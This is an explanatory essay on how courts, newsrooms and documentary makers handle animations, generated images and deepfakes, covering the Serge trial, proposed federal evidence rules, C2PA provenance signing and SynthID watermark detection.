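In January 2001 Michael Serge, a former lieutenant of detectives, shot his wife Jennifer three times in their home in Pennsylvania. He said she had attacked him with a knife, and alternatively that he had been too drunk to intend to kill. The prosecution said he had killed her deliberately, then moved her body and put a knife near it to suggest self-defence.

Prosecutors showed the jury a fifteen-second animation of their theory of where the couple were in the living room, how their bodies were positioned, and the order and paths of the bullets. In the animation, Serge shot his wife in the lower back and then, as she knelt, through the heart. A knife appeared in the last scene but was never in her hand.

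Randy Matzkanin, whose company made the animation, testified that the animators built the room mainly from police measurements and used photographs for details such as colour. For the shooting, they relied on the opinions of a pathologist, Gary Ross, and a state trooper, Brad Beach, who had reconstructed the scene. They sent drafts to the prosecution and revised them to match those opinions. Ross could give reasons for the kneeling pose, including the bullet paths and a graze on the victim's cheek. The graze was consistent with her falling onto her glasses from about 18 to 24 inches.

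The animators used stock models with no facial expressions or lifelike movements. They left out sound, blood and wounds, as well as transitions between scenes that might suggest a storyline. The court contrasted this with presentations that could lead jurors to decide based on emotion.

Before the jury saw the animation, the judge explained how it differed from a simulation and compared it to a witness fanning through a stack of sketches. He said it illustrated the two experts' opinions and was only as good as the testimony and assumptions behind it. He told jurors they could accept or reject all or part of it and should not "confuse art with reality". He repeated the warning before they deliberated, and they convicted Serge of first-degree murder.

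On appeal, the state supreme court approved the animation. It held that an animation must be relevant, must fairly and accurately represent the evidence it is meant to portray, and must not carry a danger of unfair prejudice that outweighs its value as evidence. The defence had objected that the experts' findings did not support several details, including Serge's two-handed grip on the gun and his combat-style crouch. The court replied that no reconstruction can recover the exact pose of every finger, and that the defence had been free to question the witnesses about such choices.

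That reply is reasonable for the fingers but weaker for the crouch. A man in a steady, trained stance looks in control of himself, and the jury had to decide, among other things, whether Serge was in control. Matzkanin said the poses stayed within the experts' findings, but he did not say they were certain to be accurate. The animators drew the crouch as solidly as the bullet paths, although the evidence for it was much weaker, and a juror who had forgotten the cross-examination could not tell this from the picture. They could have shown the bullet paths with a plain upright figure, or with no gunman at all.

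The court also cited a 1999 experiment by Bennett, Leibman and Fetter, which suggested that animations have a negligible measurable effect on jurors when they present no new information. That finding doesn't cover an animation showing a crouch that the evidence doesn't support, because the crouch is new information.

In a concurring opinion, Justice Castille (2006) warned that a computer animation is not inherently neutral, since the animators had altered this one until it satisfied the prosecution's witnesses. He was also troubled that it had apparently cost between $10,000 and $20,000, while the defendant, Serge, said that his entire publicly funded defence had a budget of $10,000. Castille thought that testimony and diagrams would have served the jury just as well, and that it might be wisest to exclude an animation when the defendant cannot afford an equivalent. The majority told trial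 judges to consider the disparity in resources when they assess prejudice. Justice Eakin objected that relevance should decide what a jury sees, whatever each side can spend.

The majority expected animations to get cheaper, and generators have made video very cheap. That helps poor defendants, but it also removes a safeguard. Matzkanin worked on his fifteen-second animation for more than ten months, checking it against what the experts believed. Someone who can produce a video in a few minutes has much less reason to go through it with a pathologist.

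### Federal Rule of Evidence 107

Since December 2024, US federal courts have had a separate rule for pictures of this kind. Rule 107 covers illustrative aids, which help jurors understand evidence or argument but are not evidence. *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* contains the rule's text and official commentary. The drafters avoided the older term "demonstrative evidence", which the Pennsylvania court had used, because courts disagreed about what it meant.

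Whether something is an illustrative aid depends on how a party uses it. The commentary lists photographs and computer simulations as possible aids. If the engineer offers her simulation to prove that the van was doing 60, it is evidence and has to meet stricter rules. If she has already testified to the speed and uses the simulation only to explain her testimony, it can be an aid.

The judge may allow the aid unless its usefulness to jurors is "substantially" outweighed by the danger that it will prejudice them unfairly, confuse or mislead them, or waste time. This is more lenient than the test in *Commonwealth v. Serge*, under which a judge may exclude an animation if the dangers outweigh its value at all. The commentary emphasizes the risk that jurors will mistake an aid for evidence of the disputed event. A judge can address this risk by ordering changes, so a federal judge could have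 allowed the *Serge* animation without the crouch.

Jurors may not take an aid into the jury room unless all parties consent or the judge finds good cause. If they do take it, the judge must tell them, if any party asks, that it proves nothing. The drafters worried that jurors who had the aid without the witness would give that witness's testimony too much weight or misunderstand what the aid was for. The parties must also enter the aid into the trial record when practicable, which lets an appeal court see what the jurors saw.

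An earlier draft of the rule required lawyers to give the other side notice of their aids. According to committee minutes published by U.S. Courts, critics objected that lawyers make some aids on the spot, and that notice of aids for opening and closing arguments could reveal their private preparation. The final rule leaves notice to the judge's discretion. That makes sense for a sketch on a flip chart, but the opposing side needs time to study an animation frame by frame and check which details have support. In *Commonwealth v. Serge*, Chief Justice Cappy wanted a hearing before trial whenever prosecutors planned to show an animation. Federal judges would do well to adopt that practice, whichever side offers the animation.

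At least 18 federal decisions addressed the rule in its first ten months, according to *How New Rule On Illustrative Aids Is Faring In Federal Courts* (Glover, Patel and Yu, 2025). In *Heil v. Batie Cattle Co.*, a court in Nebraska refused to exclude an expert's computer-generated images and animations, because the expert could use them as aids. In a New York case, one party had made videos from screenshots of two computer programs. The court said that the videos could be evidence if the party authenticated the screenshots, and that jurors could still watch them as aids if it did not. The category might therefore become a loophole, because jurors would see the same videos whatever their legal status.

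### Illustrations in the news

No judge explains a newspaper's pictures to its readers, and the newspaper can't control where readers share them. Magazines have traditionally used the credit "photo-illustration" for pictures that someone has staged, combined or altered to express an idea. The credit helps only readers who find it and know the term, and few people who saw *Time*'s O. J. Simpson cover would have found it.

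Many newsrooms have extended the label to generated pictures. The *Guide des bonnes pratiques IA* (2023) of France Médias Monde, France's international public broadcaster, requires a clear label on illustrations made with AI. Other outlets have a stronger rule, that an illustration should not look like a photograph. Citoyens, a French local news site, promises in its *Charte IA* (2024) not to depict people or places with generated images that give the impression of a news photograph. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle sees "no value in publishing photorealistic images generated by AI", as its then editor-in-chief wrote in a passage quoted in DW Innovation's *The Visual AI Revolution That Isn't Yet*.

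The stronger rule still allows many uses of generated art. *Cosmopolitan*'s 2022 cover showed a generated astronaut striding across Mars in a retro electronic style, and probably few readers mistook it for a photograph. DW Innovation also mentions the Slovak newspaper *Dennik N*, whose editors often illustrate articles with Midjourney and discuss the practice openly. Some editors argue that a picture made for an article about hacking is better than another stock photograph of a hooded man at a keyboard. They have a point, since the stock photograph records only a model in a studio and gives readers no information about the hacking.

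*First opinion of the Council for Journalistic Ethics and Mediation* (Blocman, 2025) describes a French case in which labelling a generated image was not enough. In March 2025 the games website Jeuxvideo.com reported on a survey about young people's punctuality, which it joked would have enraged Steve Jobs, the late co-founder of Apple. It ran a generated image of Jobs with his face contorted in anger. A reader complained to the CDJM, the French press council, and the site added the notice "Image generated by AI" after the council contacted it. The council ruled in July 2025 that the site had still breached its duty of accuracy, because many readers may miss a caption or credit. Experiments on labels can test that assumption. The council rejected a separate complaint that the image offended Jobs's dignity.

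A reader could easily have taken the picture for an old photograph of Jobs losing his temper, and Jobs was a real man whose temper people have opinions about. The ruling can still look excessive for a joke about lateness, because nobody would have made an important decision based on the picture. But the site could have made the same joke with a caricature and lost almost nothing by giving up realism, which is a good reason for a strict rule in cases like this.

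The council allows realistic generated images in reports about such images, since a journalist can hardly explain a fake without showing it. It recommends adding a visible, explicit notice in case someone reuses the picture.

### Amnesty International's pictures of Colombia

In spring 2023, Amnesty International's Norwegian branch posted three generated images of protest and police brutality in Colombia to mark two years since the 2021 protests. The United Nations had found in a report that the security forces committed serious human rights violations during those protests. The branch disclosed in the post that AI had made the images, TechSpot reported.

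Viewers still noticed the images' warped faces, outdated police uniforms and Colombian flag with its stripes in the wrong order, according to Deccan Herald's *Amnesty retracts AI generated images of 2021 Colombian protests after backlash* (2023). Amnesty answered that it wanted to protect protesters from state retaliation. Many had covered their faces out of fear, and the authorities were still trying to prosecute some of them, it said in a statement quoted in Australian Photography's *Amnesty deletes AI images following global backlash*. Amnesty then removed the images, saying it did not want the criticism to distract from the victims.

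Amnesty's defence, that generated images protected protesters from being identified, deserves more credit than it got. Amnesty had used real photographs in earlier reports, and blurring the faces might not have been enough, because police can recognise a jacket, a tattoo or a friend standing alongside. A generated protester would resemble someone who was there only by chance. But a drawing gives the same protection, and nothing in Amnesty's explanation required the pictures to look like photographs.

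The images' realism also risked harming the people Amnesty wanted to help. CathNews NZ's *Amnesty International uses AI generated images of Colombian human rights abuses* (2023) reported that critics feared the images would damage advocacy groups, which already face governments trying to cast doubt on genuine footage. A police spokesman who wants to dismiss a real video of a beating can point out that Amnesty has published fake images, without mentioning that they were labelled. That argument would be harder to make if Amnesty had published a charcoal sketch.

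### Re-enactments and generated scenes in documentaries

Documentary makers have long staged scenes, and audiences have learned to recognise many of them. anlen and Cizek cite *Waltz With Bashir* (2008), which uses animation, and *The Act of Killing* (2012), which uses re-enactments. Viewers of both can see that they are watching the film makers' version of events. *Stories We Tell* (2012) revealed its re-enactments only at the end, which is fair to viewers who watch to the end but not to somebody who sees only a clip from the middle.

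Film makers do not yet have a cinematic language for generated scenes, Stephanie Jenkins said in NBCU Academy's *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of Generative AI in Documentaries*. Jenkins co-founded the Archival Producers Alliance, a group of documentary researchers and producers that formed in 2023 after its members began seeing generated "historical" photographs in documentaries. The group launched its guidelines in September 2024 with the support of dozens of film organisations and of directors including Ken Burns and Michael Moore, according to Nieman Lab.

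In its guidelines on generative AI in documentaries (available in French as *Lignes directrices pour l'utilisation de l'IA générative dans les documentaires*), the Archival Producers Alliance asks film makers to keep archive material in its original form or tell the audience about the change. If a director turns a still photograph of a flooded bridge into a moving shot, viewers may conclude that somebody filmed the scene. If the director widens the photograph with generative fill to suit a modern screen, the model may add people or buildings that change its meaning.

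During editing, the team should put a temporary watermark on every generated shot so that nobody mistakes it for archive footage. It should also keep a cue sheet, like the one used for a film's music, that lists each shot's prompt, software version, date, reference material and position in the film. Squire (2025), in *Spotlight on Work of the Archival Producers Alliance*, describes a case in which such a list would be easy to write. For the documentary *On Top*, the director Haley Watson wanted her subject, Jaime, to read from old diaries in the voice they had before they transitioned. Jaime took part throughout. The words came from the diaries, the inflections from Jaime's new reading, and the sound of the voice from a model that used earlier recordings.

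A film maker could not trace every detail of a generated street scene to a source, because neither the prompt nor a reference photograph on the cue sheet would show where the face of a woman in the crowd came from.

For audiences, the guidelines suggest a caption or watermark on the shot, a distinctive border, a change in aspect ratio, or a narrator who explains the shot. They advise against relying only on a notice at the beginning or end, because teachers and advertisers often use excerpts. Rachel Antell, another co-founder, told NBCU Academy that filmmakers need to be more explicit when a generated element represents a specific time, place or person. This is a sensible way to limit labeling, since a generated shot of generic clouds can do little to mislead viewers.

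The guidelines do not cover minor retouching, restoration or enlargement. That exemption looks too broad now that the tools for these jobs also add detail that was not in the original. anlen and Cizek describe an enlarged still of Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, from a blurry video of her testimony. People online compared the face with other photographs and concluded that she was someone else. The forensic expert Hany Farid attributed the differences to invented detail and optical distortion. A documentary maker who enlarged the same video could create the same confusion and might not think the guidelines required a label.

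### Measured, inferred and unknown

Investigators who reconstruct places have to combine evidence of very different quality in one model. In 2016, Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, worked with Amnesty to model Saydnaya, a Syrian prison that outside observers could not enter. Satellite images showed the building from above, but the team had to reconstruct the interior from the memories of former detainees, who had spent much of their time in darkness and often remembered sounds better than sights. Deutsche Welle is now testing whether generative tools can speed up this work, for instance by turning a witness's description of a cell in a secret prison into a 3D model.

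Suppose a former prisoner says that a cell was six paces long. If a pace is between 0.6 and 0.8 metres, the cell was between 3.6 and 4.8 metres long. A satellite image shows that the cell block is 13 metres long, and a second prisoner remembers three equal cells in a row. Each cell can then be at most a third of 13 metres long, so the range narrows to between 3.6 and about 4.3 metres. The length of the block is measured, and the length of the cell is inferred. If neither prisoner remembers the door, its colour and material are unknown.

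An ordinary 3D program needs one position for the end wall. If the modeller picks 4 metres and gives the wall a concrete texture, the image hides this uncertainty. The modeller could instead draw the outer walls solid, show the possible positions of the inner wall as a translucent band, and leave a plain gap for the door. An image generator would probably fill that gap with a rusty steel door, which viewers could remember better than anything else in the room even though it has the least evidence behind it.

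These markings show how uncertain each part is only if the investigators have understood their evidence correctly. Abu-Fadel (2026) recounts in *AI fakes make visual investigations harder to trust* that after the explosion at the Al-Ahli hospital complex in Gaza City on 17 October 2023, news organisations studied the same bystander footage and reached conflicting conclusions. The Associated Press amended its investigation when new videos appeared, though it stood by its broader assessment. If an investigator has misread a video, a translucent band around the wrong trajectory will not help. A second model showing the rival explanation is more useful, as a defendant's own animation would be in court.

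Investigators also have to infer more of each model than they used to, because they have fewer sources to measure and compare. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* says that far less public footage has come out of Iran and Gaza than out of Syria and Ukraine. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April 2026.

### When the picture travels alone

Courts, newsrooms and film makers use much the same methods. They link each element to a source, state what is uncertain, put a label inside the frame, and use a style that nobody would mistake for a photograph. All four can work while the picture stays where its maker put it, but they differ greatly in how much remains when someone copies the picture and posts it elsewhere.

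The list of sources is usually the first thing a reconstruction loses. In the Serge trial, Ross gave his reasons for the kneeling pose in his testimony, so anyone who saw only the animation would not have learned them. A cue sheet may never leave the production office. Testimony and cue sheets can help someone check a reconstruction, but that person has to know that it is a reconstruction and find out who made it.

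When a picture is shared without its caption, words such as "may have" are lost. Uncertainty drawn into the picture itself lasts longer, so an engineer reconstructing a flood could show the possible water levels on a bridge as a shaded band between two lines. If she instead published separate pictures of the lowest and highest levels, people could share the more alarming one alone, and it would look like her only estimate.

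A label inside the frame stays with the picture unless somebody crops it out. Placing the label across the middle makes cropping harder but hides part of the image. Generative fill can now replace the label with plausible water or sky. Even an intact label fails if viewers cannot read its language or if the picture is shrunk to a thumbnail.

A drawn style is the most durable of the four because it is in every part of the image. If someone crops the engineer's watercolour of the flood, what remains still looks like a watercolour. The painting can mislead people about the height of the water, and a clean technical drawing may look more authoritative than its data justify, but few people will think a camera recorded either one. The style can't stop someone from feeding the watercolour into a generator and asking for a photograph, but that person could get a similar picture by typing a description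 of a flooded bridge.

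## How courts decide whether an image is genuine

A court case can depend on whether a camera recorded a realistic image. In US federal courts, the judge and jury share responsibility for deciding this. The judge's role is small, and a committee has debated for three years whether to expand it.

### The low bar in Rule 901

Suppose the café owner sues the insurer and offers as evidence a picture said to show brown water halfway up the café's door on 14 March. Before jurors can see the picture, the owner has to authenticate it, which means showing the court that it is what the owner says it is. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, the judge asks only whether a reasonable juror could find the picture genuine. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the advisory committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, calls this standard "a mild one" in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence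 Rules* (2025). A judge who thought the picture was probably not genuine would still let jurors see it if a reasonable juror could find that it probably was, unless another rule kept it out.

The owner will usually call a witness. A waiter who was there can testify that the picture shows the door as he saw it, even if somebody else took it. If nobody was there, the owner can instead offer evidence that the process that made the image produces accurate results, including, for a security camera, how the system records and stores footage. Some items, such as newspapers and sealed public records, need no witness under Rule 902.

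Once the judge admits the picture, the jury decides whether to believe it. The insurer can cross-examine the waiter, call an expert and argue that the picture is a fake.

This arrangement depends on witnesses noticing when a picture is wrong. The waiter remembers a flood, so a generated picture of one at the right door may look right to him. Voices raise the same problem. In *Burnley v. Valentin* (2026), a federal case in Virginia, the defendant said a recorded phone call was a deepfake, meaning a realistic fake made with AI. The court accepted the recording after a witness who knew the defendant's voice identified it. In papers that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its May meeting, Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, criticises the ruling because deepfakes can fool people who know the voice. The recording may well have been genuine,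 but the court used a poor test to decide.

### Fakes that reached a court

In 2025, Judge Victoria Kolakowski of California's Alameda County Superior Court dealt with a fake that was much easier to detect. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted two videos of a woman apparently giving testimony. The judge could compare them with another exhibit that showed the real woman. The figures in the videos spoke in a monotone, paused in the wrong places and moved their mouths out of time with the words. A different exhibit showed a man in colour against a black-and-white background from a doorbell camera. One video's metadata (the descriptive data attached to the file) listed an iPhone 6, but the plaintiffs' account depended on features found only in the iPhone 15 and later.

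Kolakowski dismissed the whole case, which was a sensible penalty because a party who risks losing only the fake exhibit has little reason not to submit one. She also suspected other exhibits, but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to examine them. Capra describes the video evidence as apparently one of the worst deepfakes ever, so the case is weak evidence that judges can catch more convincing ones.

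A false recording can also cause harm before a judge examines it. The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, found a Texas case in which an informant gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led to an innocent person's indictment. The government later had the charges dismissed without explaining why. The details emerged only in January 2026, at the informant's sentencing for obstruction of justice.

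### Real footage that someone calls fake

The more people know about deepfakes, the easier it becomes to deny a genuine recording. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". In *State v. Amyda* (2026), an Iowa man on trial for sexual abuse argued that a video of him committing it might be a deepfake. The appeals court found no evidence for this and held that the trial judge had rightly admitted the video. But it treated the accusation as a matter for the jury, and the defendant had argued at trial, without evidence, that the video was fake. A defendant has little to lose by trying this argument, though experiments would be needed to show whether it persuades jurors.

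Answering such a claim can be expensive. In *DeMissie v. Ford* (2026), a man suing a Nevada casino after a scuffle with its guards said someone had altered the footage to add words he never spoke. His evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's video. The police produced a sworn statement from a systems administrator, the casino's owner produced a report from a forensic analyst, and the judge watched the footage before rejecting the claim. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that an Ontario court rejected a similar challenge to police body-camera footage in *R. v. Medow* (2025).

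New York's highest court took a different approach in *Matter of M.S.* in February 2026. A family court had received videos that appeared to show an adult sexually abusing a child. By four votes to three, the judges held that nobody had properly authenticated them. The furniture in the videos matched the real room, but the majority said this did not authenticate them because most fabricated videos borrow real details. The majority also noted that someone with technical skill had had custody of the files. In dissent, Judge Singas called the deepfake claim "patently baseless" and objected that the majority was demanding expert testimony to rebut it.

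The majority was right about the furniture, since generators can work from photographs of a real room. But weak proof that a video is genuine is not evidence that it is fake, and many people have technical skill. If other courts follow this ruling, someone who cannot afford an expert may be unable to use a genuine recording of abuse as evidence because the other side called it a deepfake.

Judges already have some ways to stop lawyers from telling jurors that no recording can be trusted. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration of how easily anyone can fake a text message, because the defence had not connected it to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a New York federal court threw out a judgment for the defendant after defence counsel told jurors, without basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

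### Draft Rule 901(c), step by step

The committee has drafted an addition to Rule 901 that would discourage baseless accusations and make it harder to show a jury a suspicious recording. If the insurer said the café picture was a deepfake, it would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone had fabricated all or part of the picture with generative AI. A river gauge reading that showed the water stayed low that day would probably be enough, but pointing out that such pictures are easy to make would not.

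The owner would then have to persuade the judge that the picture was more likely authentic than not. The judge who put the chance at 40 per cent would now have to exclude it. The waiter's testimony would ordinarily no longer be enough, but the owner could hand over the phone. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner whose article Capra excerpts, looks at where a photograph sits among the others in the camera roll, when the operating system recorded the file and which application created it. If the owner succeeded, jurors would see the picture, but the insurer could still argue that it was fake.

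The draft also covers items that need no witness under Rule 902. It requires the challenger to give notice before trial, unless the judge excuses this, so that the other side has time to respond.

At the committee's May meeting, Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could produce the initial evidence of fabrication if the best deepfakes are undetectable. Capra replied that the challenger might find signs outside the picture, such as the device it came from. Judge Furman had the opposite worry, that a defendant might need only a sworn statement that he was not the person in the video.

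Judges would probably apply this step unevenly. The Federal Judicial Center asked judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge what they would require. Of the 679 who answered, 283 wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 240 would accept a reasoned argument, and 22 wanted expert evidence. The committee should say in its official commentary that a sworn denial alone is not enough, because a guilty defendant has a strong reason to lie. The court can check proof that he was in another city.

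### Why the committee is holding the draft back

Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee knows of few cases in which courts have had to deal with possible deepfakes. It plans to keep the text ready in case that changes. Of the 931 federal judges who responded to the Federal Judicial Center's survey (45 per cent of those invited), only 15 had encountered a deepfake challenge. Five of those 15 wanted new rules, compared with 55 per cent of the judges without that experience. This gives some support to those who think courts can cope, though the group of 15 is tiny.

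The survey is much weaker evidence of how many fakes reach court, because it counted challenges, and nobody challenges a fake they don't suspect. A low count could mean either that fakes are rare or that they are convincing enough to go unnoticed.

Waiting also has a drawback because federal rules change slowly. Even if the committee had published the draft in summer 2026, it could not have taken effect before December 2028.

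### Proposed Rule 707

The committee's other proposal deals with evidence that everyone agrees came from a machine. Suppose police run a face from a surveillance video through a recognition program, and the officer who ran it tells the jury that the face matched the defendant. A human examiner who gave that opinion would have to satisfy Rule 702, the federal rule on expert testimony. But the officer offers no expert opinion, so Rule 702 may not apply, and jurors may hear about the match even if no one has shown that the program is reliable.

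Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the standards for expert testimony to the output itself. The party offering the output would have to show that it helps the jury, rests on sufficient data, and comes from reliable methods reliably applied to the case. The rule could also apply to AI-enhanced video like that in *State v. Puloka*, if a party offered it without an expert. It would not help against a deepfake, because someone offering a deepfake presents it as an ordinary recording, not as a program's conclusion.

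The committee published the proposal in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline of 16 February 2026. Three supported the rule without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it.

Supporters said the problem already exists, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal defender in Idaho, wrote that trial judges often settle these disputes without a written opinion, so the lack of reported cases proves little. She also warned that machine output looks objective to jurors even when nobody knows its error rate. She accepted that a plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but argued that if someone uses an AI tool to infer the owner's key contacts from that copy, the result needs the same scrutiny as an expert's opinion.

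The Justice Department replied that existing rules already let judges demand an expert and that the problem had yet to appear in court. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Many critics disliked the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, noted in its February comment, *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), that the term literally covers a computer printout. It also argued that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony, not less.

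That last worry had some basis, because the published text could have seemed to invite parties to replace a human expert with a printout. The committee's revised draft largely addresses this. A party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances. The revision also replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and requires notice to the other side.

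On 7 May 2026 the advisory committee decided not to seek another round of comments on the revised rule. Instead, it planned to discuss both AI proposals with technologists and litigators at a conference on 15 October. Its parent body, the Standing Committee, received the draft in June for information only. On 16 October, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta that deepfakes could cause difficulties for US courts. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

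### What states and Canada are doing

State courts may see more deepfakes than federal courts because they handle most family disputes. Louisiana's Act 250 of 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. This should catch some clients who try to deceive their lawyers, but it does not apply to people who represent themselves. Officials in New York, California and Texas have also worked on policies for deepfake evidence. A partnership between the National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute advises judges to ask where a suspicious item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone changed it and what corroborates it.

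Such questions matter most when the accused is absent. Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana told NBC News that his wife could clone his voice, make a threatening message and take it to any courthouse, where a judge would sign a restraining order "every single time". Judges often issue emergency orders after hearing only one side. Draft Rule 901(c) would not help at that stage, because it applies only when an opponent challenges the recording.

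In October 2026 the Canadian Judicial Council published guidance on how existing evidence law applies to digital evidence. Lee reports that, under the guidance, judges should neither accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario is going further, with draft civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes.

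### Whether the existing rules are enough

The law professor Ed Cheng argues that the United States needs no special rule. He points out that jurors also overrate eyewitnesses, and that courts generally respond with cross-examination, expert evidence and occasional warnings. He also argues that if anyone can make a convincing video, jurors will learn to trust a video only as far as they trust its source. Some committee members added that courts have long handled forged documents, and that offering a deepfake as genuine is a crime.

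Capra replies that jurors could be fooled for a long time before they adjust, and that a general distrust of video would make them doubt genuine and fake recordings alike. Suppose jurors learn that 20 of every 100 disputed videos are fake, and so give each one an 80 per cent chance of being genuine. They are right on average, but they trust the 20 fakes far too much and the 80 genuine videos too little, so somebody still has to examine each disputed video.

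Furman argued that the judge should do this because jurors find it difficult to disregard a recording of a defendant committing a crime. He cited no experiment, but the claim is plausible, and keeping a fake from jurors avoids the problem. Shapiro doubted that judges would be any better at spotting deepfakes. They may not be, but before trial a judge can hear experts and give them time to examine the phone, while jurors have to decide from whatever the parties present.

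The existing rules are adequate when a challenger claims without evidence that a recording is fake, and courts in Iowa and Nevada have rejected such claims. The rules are too weak when the challenger has real evidence of fabrication, because a witness who recognises the voice or the room can still be enough to put the recording before the jury. The higher standard in draft Rule 901(c) would fix that, and the small number of known cases is a poor reason to delay it, since rules take years to adopt.

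The higher standard could still hurt a poor defendant whose genuine phone video shows that he was elsewhere. If prosecutors produced some evidence of fabrication, he might need a forensic examiner to get the video before the jury. Federal judges can already appoint experts and should be ready to do so in such a case.

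## Provenance data and watermarks

In a lawsuit, the café owner can hand over the phone for an examiner to check for signs of where the picture came from. People who see the picture on social media can't have the phone examined. Camera makers, software companies and AI developers have therefore built systems that add provenance data to images. This is information about how a picture was made and edited, attached to the file or hidden in the pixels.

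### How a device signs a picture

The main system for attaching provenance data to images is C2PA, an open standard named after the industry group that develops it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Apps show this data to users under the name "Content Credentials".

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of the flooded bridge with a camera that supports C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*. Under this specification, the camera writes statements about the picture, including information about the camera itself, and adds a thumbnail. It calculates a hash of the image, like the one forensic examiners use to check that evidence has not changed. It then lists all this in one document, signs it, and stores the package in the image file.

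The camera signs a document with a private key, which it keeps secret, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A toy version of RSA, a common signing method, shows how this works. The private key is 7, the public key is 3, and both sides divide by 33 and keep the remainder. If the document's hash is 4, the camera calculates 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16, and uses 16 as the signature. To check it, a viewer's software calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves 4, the original hash. If someone alters the document so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, so the two no longer match. Real RSA keys have hundreds of digits, so there is no practical way to work out the private key from the public one. Because the signed document contains the hash of the picture, altering a single pixel also causes a mismatch.

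Later programs add their own entries, much as a forensic examiner logs each step. If the photographer lightens the shadow under the arches in editing software that supports C2PA, the software records the change, keeps the camera's entry and signs the new version with its own key. If she pastes in a tree trunk from another photograph, the software lists both photographs as "ingredients".

This history can have gaps. The finished file usually doesn't contain the ingredients' original pixels, so a viewer has to rely on the editing software's record that it checked them. A program that doesn't support C2PA may also crop the picture without recording the crop. According to C2PA, whoever signs the next version then implicitly vouches for that change.

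### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular device or program signed the picture and that nobody has changed the picture or its history since. Checking software also looks up the signer on a list of trusted signers. But the standard does not test whether the signed statements are true, and its core version does not cover the identity of the people involved. In practice, the signer is often a make of camera or a company's software. Extensions let people add their names, which might be useful to a news agency, though a witness to police violence might not want to be identified.

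A signature can't show that nobody staged the scene or that the caption is true. If the café owner asked a customer to wade through the water again for the camera, the camera would sign the picture as usual. It would also sign a photograph of a monitor displaying a generated flood, the trick that worried forensic researchers in the World Press Photo contest. And if a phone that generates detail turns "mail" into "mall" before signing the file, the signature protects the wrong word.

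The proof also depends on the device's security. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates it had issued for its Z6III camera after a photographer got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

Image generators can use the same standard to sign a statement that they made a picture. This statement is easier to believe than a camera's, because many people want to pass off generated images as genuine photographs and few have a reason to do the reverse.

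### How an invisible watermark works

Signed data is stored alongside the pixels in a file, so copying only the pixels loses it. An invisible watermark avoids this by slightly changing the pixels. The best-known system is SynthID, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues reported in *SynthID-Image* (2025) that the system had already marked more than ten billion images and video frames.

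SynthID uses two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. After a generator finishes a picture, the encoder adds a faint pattern across it. The decoder later examines a picture, without access to the original or the prompt, and gives it a higher score if the pattern seems to be present. The pattern can also hold a short code, which can distinguish the companies that share the system. The version for partner companies fits 136 bits into an image of 512 by 512 pixels.

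Someone then has to decide how high a score counts as a detection. Gowal and colleagues recommend comparing the score with those of n pictures known to have no watermark. If k of them score at least as high as the picture in question, the calculation is

p = (k + 1)/(n + 1)

If four of 9,999 unmarked pictures score as high as the picture being checked, p is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. If the service reports a watermark only when p is 0.001 or less, it should wrongly flag at most about one unmarked picture in a thousand, provided that the pictures it checks resemble the comparison set. The service can also compare the score with those of marked pictures, and decline to answer when the score is ambiguous.

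The researchers used the partner version to watermark 10,000 photographs, applied 30 common changes, such as compression, cropping and colour shifts, and set the detector to a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. The detector found 99.98 per cent of the watermarks when the strength of each change varied at random, and 99.72 per cent when every change was at its strongest. The best rival found 90.62 and 83.37 per cent respectively. Google was testing its own product, and these figures cover everyday changes, not deliberate attempts to defeat the system. The researchers concede that perfect security is impossible.

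Even a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent matters when a service checks pictures in bulk. Suppose it checks a million pictures, of which 10,000 are marked. It would find 9,998 of the marked pictures and wrongly flag 990 of the unmarked ones, so about one flag in eleven would be wrong. A platform that labels pictures automatically should therefore use a stricter setting than a journalist checking a single suspicious image, even if it misses more generated pictures.

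### How the methods compare

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists several things that can break or remove C2PA data, including resizing, screenshots and file format changes. It describes watermarks as more durable but less informative. The table also compares visible labels.

| | Signed C2PA data | Invisible watermark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
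| After a screenshot | Lost | Often still detectable | Stays unless someone crops it out |
| After compression | Often lost when a platform re-saves the file | Usually still detectable | Stays, though small text may blur |
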